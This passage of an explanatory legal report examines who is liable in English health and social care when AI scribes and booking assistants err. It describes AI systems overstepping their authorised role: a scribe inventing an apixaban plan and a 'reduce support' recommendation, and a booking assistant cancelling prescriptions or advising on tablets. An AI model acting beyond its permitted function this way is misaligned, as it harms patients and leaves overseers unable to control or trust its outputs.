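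Staff may be slow to learn from their mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI system that wrongly sorted fictional patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The doctors then treated a series of these patients and saw results that contradicted the sorting, but struggled to learn from them. Doctors may also overestimate their resistance to AI suggestions. One German GP trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it", but three trainees in the study admitted that an output had nearly swayed them.

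None of these experiments quite reproduces the apixaban note. The participants knew which advice came from AI and had been asked to make a diagnosis. A GP checking a scribe's draft sees what appears to be a record of her own decisions, which could make an invented decision harder to spot. To test this, researchers would have to plant false treatment plans in draft notes and count how many doctors signed them.

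### A reasonable check when there is too much to read

*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find than additions because the reader has to remember what was left out.

The difficulty is that editing takes time. In simulations covered by the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a GP who sees 30 patients a day would spend two and a quarter hours editing. 24x7's *Evidence Grows AI Scribe Accuracy Concerns Remain* reports that doctors in a randomised trial at UCLA Health in California took 4 minutes 30 seconds to write a note before they received a scribe called Nabla, and 3 minutes 49 seconds afterwards. A comparison group without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so the scribe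 itself saved roughly 23 seconds per note. The simulations and the trial involved different products and settings, but a thorough edit could easily use up all the time a scribe saves.

Even projects designed to find errors examine only a fraction of the notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them.

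English courts have not decided how closely a doctor must read an AI draft. The guidance summarised by Essex LMC requires GPs to validate all of it, and a claimant would quote that. A court would probably care most about whether the GP had read every diagnosis, drug, dose, allergy and follow-up instruction, since a colleague may act on any of those without asking her. She would also be wise to read the draft before the next patient comes in, because her memory of the consultation is the main safeguard against omissions, and by evening she will have seen 20 other patients.

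Being busy is a weak excuse. In *Wilsher*, one of the judges accepted that courts should make allowances for doctors working in "battle conditions", but he meant emergencies, and a full clinic is routine. If a GP can't check her drafts in the time she has, she should tell the partners, and stop using the scribe if nothing changes. This is hard to do when the partners introduced the scribe so that she could see more patients. Their responsibility for her workload is a separate matter.

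### Professional discipline

A professional regulator can act even when there has been no injury or lawsuit. The General Medical Council's basic rules already cover AI notes. *Good Medical Practice*, as quoted by White, requires records to be "clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible", so a doctor who signs a note containing an invented plan has signed an inaccurate record. White adds that doctors should not let generative AI lead them to work outside their competence. If a GP doesn't know enough about a drug to judge the software's advice, she should ask a colleague who does.

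In September 2026 the ethicist Daniel Sokol wrote that the GMC had received referrals about doctors misusing AI, and that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in harm. Sánchez, who reports this, cautions that Sokol's article is an opinion piece. A referral is only a complaint, and the GMC may close it without making any finding.

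The Professional Standards Authority held a workshop in February 2026 on who should answer for harm involving AI. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) records the views of 17 service users, 16 people from regulators and five others. Doctors, nurses and other professionals who use AI had separate events, so the people whose conduct was in question were not represented.

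Some participants thought AI-generated records raised no new issue, because doctors have long dictated letters for someone else to type and have always had to check the result. The comparison holds for a misheard drug name, but a typist does not usually add a treatment that was not dictated. One group considered a scenario in which a dental AI system could not understand every accent. It placed most of the responsibility on the developer and some on the practice for not investigating the product before buying it. Others thought accountability for harm should rest with the whole system rather than solely with the clinician at the end of it. Participants agreed that regulators should clarify who is responsible, but did not reach a clear view on how to decide.

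Participants distinguished being responsible from deserving punishment. One group said that a professional remains responsible for how she uses AI but may not be blameworthy if her employer gave her no time to check. The group suggested guidance that staff could show employers when asking for that time. Smith and Ives (2026), in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, think the law may be harsher. Their legal analysis found a risk that a clinician who follows a wrong output could face liability, even criminal liability, because she chose to follow it. They think this could be unfair when a company designed the product to influence her or an employer told her to use it. Prosecution would be exceptional, since gross negligence manslaughter requires a death and a failure far worse than ordinary carelessness.

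A medical tribunal decides whether a doctor's fitness to practise is impaired now, so much would depend on what the GP in the apixaban case did after her mistake. If she had skimmed one note, promptly admitted it and checked more carefully afterwards, she would probably not be suspended. The risk would be greater if she had signed notes unread for months after colleagues warned her, and greater still if she had quietly changed the plan in the record after hearing about the stroke.

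## The organisation that uses the system

If the GP was negligent in signing the apixaban note, the surgery's partners are liable as her employers. Their liability is harder to determine when no member of staff was careless, either because nobody could reasonably have spotted the error or because the system dealt with the patient directly. An operator can be liable for its employees' wrongs, for breaching a duty it cannot delegate, or for its own carelessness in running the system.

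### Employees' mistakes

The law makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs as a matter of public policy, as Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Courts have extended this vicarious liability to cover wrongs by people who work much as employees do, but never wrongs by truly independent contractors.

The partners are vicariously liable for the GP's careless signature but not for the scribe's invention. This does not weaken the patient's claim, because the GP signed off the invention before her stroke. But if the scribe had altered one digit in a list of 14 drugs, and even a careful GP would have missed it, the GP would have done nothing wrong and the partners could not be vicariously liable.

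An organisation can also be liable for the carelessness of non-clinical staff. For example, a practice manager might mistakenly give an AI booking assistant access to the prescribing system. If the assistant then cancels a patient's repeat prescription, the partners are liable for any harm that results from the manager's carelessness, even though nobody intended the assistant to change prescriptions.

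Banning unapproved tools does not necessarily protect an employer from liability. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to let children help on their rounds. One milkman let a boy help anyway and injured him by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the dairy liable because the milkman was still delivering its milk. Similarly, a GP who consults a forbidden chatbot about a patient is still doing the job the surgery employs her to do.

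### The duty an organisation cannot delegate

*Woodland* arose from a school swimming lesson in Basildon in July 2000, in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury. The council did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard. An independent contractor had supplied them both, so the council was not vicariously liable for them. The Supreme Court held that the council would still be liable if they had been negligent, because it owed its pupils a duty that it could not delegate. Lord Sumption set out five conditions for such a duty:

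1. The claimant is a patient or a child, or depends on the defendant's protection for some other reason.
2. An existing relationship places her in the defendant's care, and the court can infer from it a positive duty to protect her.
3. She has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, along with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
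5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

1 Chancery Lane's *Briefing Medical Law December 2021* (2021) gives a hospital's duty to its patients as a standard example of a non-delegable duty. The duty probably extends to surgeries. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed this duty to NHS patients treated by self-employed dentists.

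The Legal Statement includes a discussion of these duties that was added after public consultation, as Mills & Reeve note. In its example, an NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. Mandagere explains that the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect was the application developer's fault, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. The trust may be able to recover some of the compensation from the developer afterwards.

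This example assumes that a trust delegates a function when it buys software, but the trust might reply that it has only bought a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a fragment from a badly made hand tool injured a worker's eye. His employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and the House of Lords held that it was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, even though an employer's duty of safety is non-delegable. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but not for patients. The trust's argument is weak for software that reads scans on its own, since the trust would otherwise pay a radiologist to read them. It is stronger for a scribe whose drafts a GP has to review.

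When a system exceeds its role, the operator has a further argument. The surgery bought the scribe to write up consultations, so it could say that it never delegated decisions about doses and that any carelessness by the vendor lay outside the delegated function. The patient would answer that accurate records are part of safe treatment, and that the surgery delegated its record-keeping and the record was wrong. She probably has the better argument about the apixaban line, because it looked like part of the note. The surgery's argument would be stronger if the vendor had added an "Insights" button overnight that produced a diagnosis. Whether an output is an error within the role or a departure from it seldom decides a negligence claim, but it might when the operator argues that it never delegated the function.

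The operator must also have undertaken to provide the service, not just arrange it. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority only had to arrange and pay for the transport. A surgery has probably delegated some of its care if it replaces its reception desk with an AI assistant, but probably not if it only tells patients about a health app they might find useful.

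### When nobody was careless

Lawyers differ over how far the Legal Statement goes. Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), interprets it to mean that the operator is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if the operator was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, describe the underlying rule more narrowly, as liability for harm caused by the third party's negligence.

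Under both descriptions, a trust is liable for its vendor's carelessness even if the trust itself was careful. The two may lead to different results if the vendor was careful too. Suppose the vendor had tested its scribe on thousands of consultations and added a filter that removed most made-up content. The surgery trained its staff, and the GP read the draft, but one wrong digit got through.

The patient would lose under the fifth *Woodland* condition. Lord Sumption described the duty as ensuring that others do the work carefully, which is less than a guarantee that it will cause no harm. He also warned against letting this exception displace the general rule that negligence requires fault, and against placing unreasonable financial burdens on public services.

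The patient's best reply is that software now does work that employees used to do. Lord Sumption made a similar point about schools, whose own staff had until recently done most of the work that schools now contract out. It seems arbitrary that a patient can recover for a secretary's careless slip but not for the same slip by a scribe. She could also cite *X v Bedfordshire* (1995), in which Lord Browne-Wilkinson suggested that a hospital can be liable for its staff's negligent acts even if the staff owed the patient no duty. If so, a court might judge the scribe's output as though a person had written it. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson was discussing human staff, and software cannot be careless in the way that people can.

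The narrower reading fits the existing cases better. The Legal Statement does not clearly reject it, because the trust in the Statement's example is trying to blame a developer that was at fault. If the narrower reading is right, a patient who sues only the surgery may still have to prove what the vendor did wrong, using documents that the vendor holds.

### Carelessness in running the system

A claim against the partners for their own negligence would concern how they chose the scribe, set it up, trained staff, monitored it and responded to problems. According to Mandagere, a court may have to consider which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Conventus Law's *New world order* discusses a trust that uses AI to read mammograms. It calls a claim over the choice of provider a last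 resort, because the patient would need the supplier's evidence and the trust's audit data to prove it.

The patient would struggle to show that the partners chose badly if they had asked the vendor how often its scribe invents material and then tried it on their own consultations. She would find it easier if they had let each doctor use whatever scribe a colleague recommended. They could not rely on a medical device certificate instead of their own checks, since none of the scribes used in the NHS is regulated as a medical device, according to The Next Web.

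Settings matter particularly when a system exceeds its role, because they often determine what the system can do. If the surgery could have switched off the "Plan" heading but never considered doing so, the patient can point to a precaution that would have cost almost nothing. For a booking assistant, the equivalent might be to block questions about medicines and pass them to a person.

The partners should also have told the GP that the scribe could write a plan nobody had discussed. But the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, so training may not be enough if the GP has no time to check. Courts can hold a health provider liable for unsafe arrangements even when they cannot identify one careless person. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), no suitably senior doctor reached a twin birth for about an hour, and the second twin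 suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable because its arrangements for summoning a doctor were inadequate or had broken down. A surgery is open to similar criticism if it relies on its GPs to check every draft but books too many patients for them to do so.

Monitoring is necessary because a system can perform worse in use than its operator believes. Sánchez describes a sepsis-prediction model that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed. An invented plan is easier to spot than a badly calibrated risk score, if someone compares a sample of drafts with what people actually said.

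If that comparison finds several invented plans, the partners have to decide whether to keep the scribe. They might reasonably keep it if they switch off the "Plan" heading and check its notes more closely. Carrying on unchanged would be hard to defend, especially after Healthwatch England's findings about wrong drugs and diagnoses became public in August 2026. The surgery also needs a way to manage without any AI system it uses. Otherwise, it may hesitate to switch off a booking assistant that has started advising patients about tablets.

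For each of these failings, the patient must show that proper care would have prevented her stroke. In the apixaban case, her lawyers have little reason to try, because the GP's carelessness is easier to prove and the surgery is liable for it anyway. A claim settled on that basis would compensate her without anyone examining how the partners chose the scribe or how many patients they booked.

### Assistants that talk to patients

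When a booking assistant advises a patient directly, no GP checks its answer. The closest English precedent is the UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would normally have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home within the hour and has permanent brain damage. He would have made a nearly full recovery if he had collapsed in hospital.

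The Court of Appeal had rejected his claim, partly because he chose to leave. The Supreme Court disagreed. The trust owed him a duty of care once staff had booked him in, which included taking care not to give him misleading information that might foreseeably lead to injury. The duty was the same whether the information came from a doctor or a receptionist. His decision to leave did not excuse the trust, because it was a foreseeable result of what he had heard.

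Suppose a surgery's booking assistant tells a registered patient with a head injury that nobody can see or advise her until Thursday, although a nurse is taking urgent calls. *Darnley* suggests that the surgery owes her a duty to take care over that information, but she still has to prove that somebody breached it. That was straightforward in *Darnley* because both receptionists on duty knew the standard procedure and nobody could explain why the man was not told about it. An AI assistant cannot be careless, so the patient would need evidence that the surgery had configured or monitored it badly, or that the vendor was at fault.

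The receptionist in *Darnley* was also doing her job, though she did it badly. The Court's remark that a receptionist cannot be expected to give medical advice would not much help a surgery whose booking assistant tells a patient to skip a tablet. A receptionist who volunteered such advice would be careless for giving it at all, and a surgery that lets its assistant answer questions about medicines has created the same risk. The surgery would be in a stronger position if the person asking were a stranger who had found the assistant online, because *Darnley* concerned someone the hospital had already accepted as a patient.

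In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal heard a dispute over a chatbot's answer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. According to a page linked from that answer, the airline did not accept claims after travel. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

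The tribunal, in British Columbia, Canada, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

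Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development, because earlier cases concerned automated tools that followed a fixed program. The decision has little authority because it is a small-claims ruling about lost money rather than an injury, and no English court has to follow it. Moffatt represented himself and an employee represented the airline, which gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal therefore found carelessness without examining how anyone had built or tested the chatbot. An English judge deciding a claim about a stroke would expect expert evidence on both.

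The chatbot in Moffatt v Air Canada made its mistake while answering the kind of question it was meant to answer. A surgery whose assistant exceeded its role could try to distinguish the case on that ground, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on what the airline had approved the chatbot to discuss. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for "all the information on its website". A patient would have as much difficulty as an airline customer in telling which of an assistant's answers the surgery had authorised.

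Legal IT Insider reports that the Legal Statement's drafters take a similar view of businesses whose chatbots give false information. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin think an organisation may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, or implies that the answers are accurate. They recommend telling users that the chatbot uses AI, that it may be wrong, and that its answers do not represent the organisation's views. The last disclaimer would seem odd on a surgery's booking assistant, since patients use it to find out what the surgery can offer them.

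A warning might affect whether it was reasonable for a patient to trust an answer, but under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 it cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. A surgery would do better to make the assistant pass questions about symptoms and tablets to a person, then test whether it does.

### What the NHS indemnity schemes cover

Whichever route succeeds, a state scheme usually pays the NHS patient's compensation. NHS Resolution, which runs the schemes in England, published guidance on AI alongside the report of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 10 September 2026 (Edmunds, 2026, *NHS Resolution supports publication of national AI Commission report*).

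The schemes cover negligence claims over NHS clinical care that involves AI, on their usual terms. The scheme for trusts also covers research and pilot projects that involve diagnosing, treating or caring for NHS patients. It also covers private patients if treating them earns income for the trust and not just for the doctor. NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the organisation that treated them than the company that made the AI.

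Staff are still covered when they use AI in ways their employer has not approved, as long as they are diagnosing, treating or caring for NHS patients in the course of their employment. A patient whose GP followed advice from a banned chatbot would therefore not lose her compensation because of the ban. The GP would not normally have to pay it herself, though she could still be disciplined for breaking the surgery's policy.

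The exception is that the schemes do not pay to defend a criminal charge if someone wilfully departs from the approved process and faces an allegation of gross negligence. NHS Resolution's wording for the exception includes "actual, or alleged, gross negligence", so even an acquitted nurse would need other funds, perhaps from a union or a medical defence organisation. On its wording, the exception does not take away the patient's compensation.

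Private providers need to check their own insurance. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from decisions made with AI. An insurer that agreed to cover a clinic's doctors may not have considered an AI assistant that advises patients with no doctor involved.

Much of the guidance concerns records. NHS Resolution advises organisations to keep the following, which the table applies to the apixaban case.

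| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Supplier contracts | Whether the vendor had to hold adequate indemnity cover, or the surgery had agreed to carry the risk |
| A log of permitted uses | Whether the partners had approved the scribe for anything beyond notes and letters |
| The tools and versions in use at any time | Whether the scribe had changed shortly before the appointment |
| Staff training | Whether the GP knew that the scribe could invent a plan |
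| Monitoring measures and alert thresholds | Whether earlier drafts had contained invented plans, and who knew |
| An audit trail of outputs and decisions | What the scribe had drafted, and whether the GP changed or questioned it |

The guidance also mentions data protection assessments, patients' consent where the organisation relies on it, and the medical literature that a patient-facing tool refers to. Version records may be the hardest to keep, because an application developer does not always know when the underlying model changes. Good records can also help the patient, since an audit showing that invented plans had appeared for months would be useful evidence against partners who had done nothing about them. But without an audit, a surgery would have little evidence that it monitored the scribe.

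NHS Resolution asks organisations to report early any potential claims over avoidable harm from AI. Early reporting would also help preserve evidence, since by the time a patient sues, the surgery may no longer have access to the version of the scribe that wrote the note.

### The first claims

Daniel Sokol reported the first claims to name AI as a possible factor in harm in September 2026. Nobody seems to have published the number of claims, the systems involved or the injuries, so it is unclear whether any of the claims concerns a system that exceeded its role. Naming AI in a claim also does not establish that it caused the harm. NHS Resolution gives no figures in its guidance and describes AI as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective".

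The claims may be difficult to count. Someone asked under freedom of information law how many claims in each year from 2014/15 to 2024/25 had technology, software or AI as a primary cause. NHS Resolution's website lists the request as *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*. The title seems to list existing categories of cause. If AI has no category, a claim over an invented dose could be recorded as a medication error or a problem with medical records, with no mention of the scribe.

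The number of claims involving AI is probably small compared with the NHS's other claims. Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines* reports that NHS Resolution received a record 15,236 new clinical negligence claims in the year to March 2026, so even 50 claims involving AI would be about a third of one per cent. Parties resolved 84% of clinical negligence claims that year without court proceedings. If claims about AI follow the same pattern, it may be years before a judge has to decide whether a non-delegable duty covers an AI scribe, and patients may receive compensation in the meantime.

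## Social care: councils, care homes and care workers

NHS indemnity schemes do not generally cover council social workers or the ordinary work of private care homes. Councils buy insurance or pay claims from their own funds, and private providers rely on commercial insurance. If its insurer refuses to pay, a small home-care agency may have little money to pay the claim itself.

The harm also tends to be different. Social workers' records inform decisions about how many hours of help a person gets at home, or whether a child stays with her parents, so an invented line can deprive someone of support without injuring anyone. Negligence law rarely compensates for that kind of loss. Most of the tools have no medical purpose, so they are not medical devices. Social Work England registers social workers, but England has no register of care workers. A care assistant who copies a false line into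 a resident's care plan answers to her employer, and the employer answers to the CQC.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, published a study of AI scribes in social work. In 2025, 85 councils were already using one such scribe (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice?*). The researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers who had used the tools, along with council managers and outside experts (Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026).

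Most of the social workers were enthusiastic, but they also described serious errors. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and one no longer turned on a laptop at weekends. One AI scribe's draft indicated suicidal thoughts in a person who had never mentioned any, and the social worker deleted the passage before it reached the record. Other errors reached people's files. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes an interviewee who had seen wrong names and talk about somebody's cat on a child's file. Another said a tool used "horrific" language about children, and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

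These are mostly errors within the role, because the councils wanted the scribes to record names and any talk of suicide correctly.

Some social workers checked each draft line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes. Nobody admitted to letting an error through, but several had seen errors in colleagues' records. Either the study attracted unusually careful people or some of them had missed mistakes of their own. The study included too few interviews to show how common the errors are.

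*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England, using different versions of a story about a needs assessment. The carers rated the process much worse on almost every measure when the story did not mention a social worker checking the AI summary. When the story did mention a check, they rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency but lower on privacy.

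A social worker's check of AI-written notes may also work less well than it appears to. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, four South Korean social workers used an experimental AI scribe for two weeks on visits to older people. They found and corrected its errors, but they also began to treat the recording and the AI's citations as a kind of authority and to measure their own observations against them. A social worker who noticed an empty fridge might then leave it out of the notes because nobody had mentioned it aloud.

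### What social workers answer for

"Social workers assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools," according to a passage Rowley quotes from the study *Scribe and Prejudice*. The tools hold each document until the worker signs it off. Parker objects that this leaves social workers responsible for risks from the underlying model that they cannot assess. Bruff says it is unclear whether the social worker, the model's developer or someone in between would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care.

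Legally, "full responsibility" is an exaggeration. The council is vicariously liable for a social worker's negligence and is normally the organisation responsible under data protection law, and legal challenges to care decisions are brought against it. The social worker's personal risk is losing her registration. Social Work England's professional standards require her to keep accurate records that show how she reached her decisions. An AI recommendation pasted into the record cannot show this, even if it is sensible, because she did not reach it herself.

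A social worker may also have trouble finding out what her employer allows. CASCAIDr reports that some councils prohibit AI scribes in statutory assessments, safeguarding work and decisions about mental capacity, while others permit them if the person consents and the worker reviews the output. Some police forces prohibit AI recording in joint meetings about a child. The same use can therefore be within a scribe's authorised role in one council and outside it in another. In research for Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, social workers and employers said the lack of a framework for practice often held them back from using AI.

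### Summaries that play down women's needs

A social worker who was present at a conversation can catch a suicidal thought invented in the summary, but she is much less likely to notice that a woman's needs are described as slightly milder than a man's would have been. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this difference using descriptions that social workers at a London council had written about 617 older people.

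Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each description, changing only the person's sex. Rickman left out texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 3,702 summaries for each sex from each model. Because the facts in each pair were the same, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the summarising model.

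Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in the words it used. Google's Gemma did.

| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of descriptions, Gemma described a man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. For a woman with identical details, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." The models rarely invented a diagnosis, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

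The effect on any one summary is small. "Unable" appeared 97 more times for men, which is fewer than three extra uses per hundred summaries. Both newer models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the descriptions were no longer than 500 words. Rickman did not test whether social workers would allocate less care after reading the milder version, but the worry is reasonable because councils allocate care according to need.

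Only someone who compares many summaries could find a bias like this, so the vendor or the council has to check for it. Councils have a legal reason to do so. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its duty under the Equality Act 2010 because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Councils owe the same duty, so a council that buys a summarising tool without asking how it treats women's records is open to the same challenge.

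### A scribe recommends a cut in support

Suppose a council has approved an AI scribe for writing up visits. A social worker reviews the care of an 84-year-old man who has early dementia, lives alone and gets 21 hours of help a week. He says he is managing fine, but his daughter says he has twice left the gas on. The scribe's draft records both remarks, then adds "Risk: low" and "Recommend reducing support to 14 hours", which nobody had discussed. The social worker corrects a misspelt name and pastes the draft into the council's system. A manager assumes the recommendation is the social worker's and stops the evening visits.

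The rating and the recommendation are outside the scribe's authorised role. But the man mainly wants his visits back, and he can seek that without proving that the software exceeded its role or that anyone was negligent. His daughter may need to act for him.

| Route | What he has to show | What he could get | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review in the High Court | The council made its decision unlawfully | An order cancelling the decision | Promptly, and within three months |
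| Data protection request | The council's record about him is inaccurate | Correction, and compensation if the breach caused damage or distress | None for the request, and the council normally has a month to reply |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | The council was at fault and he suffered injustice | A recommended apology, fresh review or payment | 12 months from learning of the problem |
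| Negligence | A duty of care, breach and resulting injury | Damages | Three years |

In a judicial review, the court decides whether the council followed the law, not how many hours of care he should have. The Care Act 2014 requires the council to meet his eligible needs and to involve him when it revises his care plan. Regulations under the Act require whoever assesses those needs to be trained and competent. The council would reply that a qualified social worker signed the recommendation. He would answer that she never considered it, and a transcript in which nobody mentions a rating or a reduction would be good evidence of that. He can also argue that the gas was obviously relevant and the manager ignored it.

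A court must normally refuse a remedy if the council would very probably have made the same decision anyway, but that would be difficult to show here. Even if he wins, the council only has to decide again, and a proper review could still result in 14 hours.

He could add a claim under the Human Rights Act 1998, though it might not be worth much money. In *McDonald v United Kingdom* (2014), a London council decided to replace a disabled woman's night-time carer with incontinence pads. The European Court of Human Rights found that this breached her right to respect for private life, but only for the year or so before the council properly revised her care plan. It awarded her 1,000 euros.

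Correcting the record would not by itself restore the visits, but it matters because the next social worker will read it. The council may reply that "Risk: low" is an opinion, which is not inaccurate merely because he disputes it. But the record presents it as the social worker's opinion, and she never formed it. Data protection law also restricts significant decisions that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement, especially if they rely on health information. If neither of the two people who handled this decision thought about the hours, he can argue that their involvement was not meaningful.

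The ombudsman is the realistic route for most families because it is free and they do not need a lawyer. They normally have to complain to the council first. The ombudsman cannot replace a properly made decision with a better one, but it does investigate faults such as a council adopting a recommendation that no person had made. The ombudsman's own recommendations do not bind the council, although councils nearly always accept them. It also takes complaints about private care providers, including from people who pay for their own care.

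### Negligence after Poole and HXA

Suppose that three weeks later, at the time of a cancelled visit, the man burns himself badly at the stove. Even with this injury, he may have nobody to sue. The GP in the apixaban case plainly owed her patient a duty of care, but it is much less certain that a council owes one to a person whose care it assesses.

In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), neighbours had abused the children of a family the council had housed. The UK Supreme Court held that the council owed the children no duty to protect them. According to Bevan Brittan's *Who holds the duty of care* (2024), a claimant who says a council should have protected her from harm by someone else has to show that it assumed responsibility for doing so, not just that it had statutory powers to help.

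The Court applied this strictly in *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023). According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the case involved two claims by people who said that a parent or a parent's partner had abused them in childhood. In HXA's case, the council had decided to do protective work with her but had not done it. The Court held that such an internal decision did not create a duty, and it stopped both claims before trial. LexisNexis' *HXA v Surrey CC* (2024) notes that a council can still assume responsibility for a child in the course of its social work, but does not do so merely by carrying out its child protection functions.

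The council would argue that the evening visits were a benefit it provided under statute, and that withdrawing them left the man no worse off than if it had never helped. He could respond that both cases concerned children whom other people had harmed, but his better argument is reliance. If the council told his daughter that he was low risk, and she would otherwise have paid for an evening carer, the council's assurance deprived him of that protection. That claim is arguable, but a court could easily reject it. The scribe makes little difference here, because he would face the same obstacle if the social worker had carelessly written the recommendation herself.

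A care home has no such defence, since it owes its residents an ordinary duty of care. Suppose a scribe writes "walks unaided" in the care plan of a resident who needs two people to help her walk, and she breaks a hip. The care assistant who followed the plan was probably not careless, because a competent care assistant would normally trust it. The senior carer who approved the plan without reading it was probably careless, and the home is liable for her carelessness. If a council arranged the placement, it may also owe the resident a non-delegable duty.

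### The child protection report in Victoria

In September 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court had to decide whether a young child needed protection from parents charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes how the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later treated the doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

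The worker's manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week later one of the department's lawyers noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment, and the department withdrew it and filed a new one. The error did not change the court's decisions about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering any personal information. The regulator concluded that the worker had probably entered names, partly because removing them and putting them back would have defeated the aim of saving time.

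The formal findings were against the department, which had seriously breached two privacy principles. These require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The department pointed to its general technology policy, its online privacy training and some briefings for managers. None of these gave ordinary staff guidance on whether or how they could use ChatGPT, and the department had not blocked the site. Nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, had visited it in the second half of 2023. Ten replied when the department asked them what they used it for.

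The department also reviewed 796 cases handled by the worker's unit over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. Reviewers often could not tell whether a bad passage came from the software or from poor social work, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The regulator ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools, block 15 named products and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and keep scanning for new ones. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, and the department had to report its progress about every six months. It could apply to lift the blocks earlier if it had strong evidence of better controls. Failure to comply was a criminal offence. The order gave the family no compensation.

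Blocking public chatbots protects confidentiality, but an approved AI scribe could write the same sentence about toys. In its response, the department acknowledged a significant risk from poorly checked output even when a tool is secure and approved.

The lawyer caught the mistake because the writing looked wrong. About 300 staff in Dumfries and Galloway regularly use a scribe, and the head of social work there, Stephen Morgan, wants managers to make sure that records are personal and do not look AI-written. That should make them better to read, but it could remove the clue that alerted the lawyer. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends making AI-generated care records clearly identifiable, which would help a judge as well as the next social worker.

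Morgan calls the scribe a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in, and explains that the council's data protection assessment assumes the tool does no analysis. The assessment would be out of date as soon as an update added a risk rating.

### What the inspectorate requires of care providers

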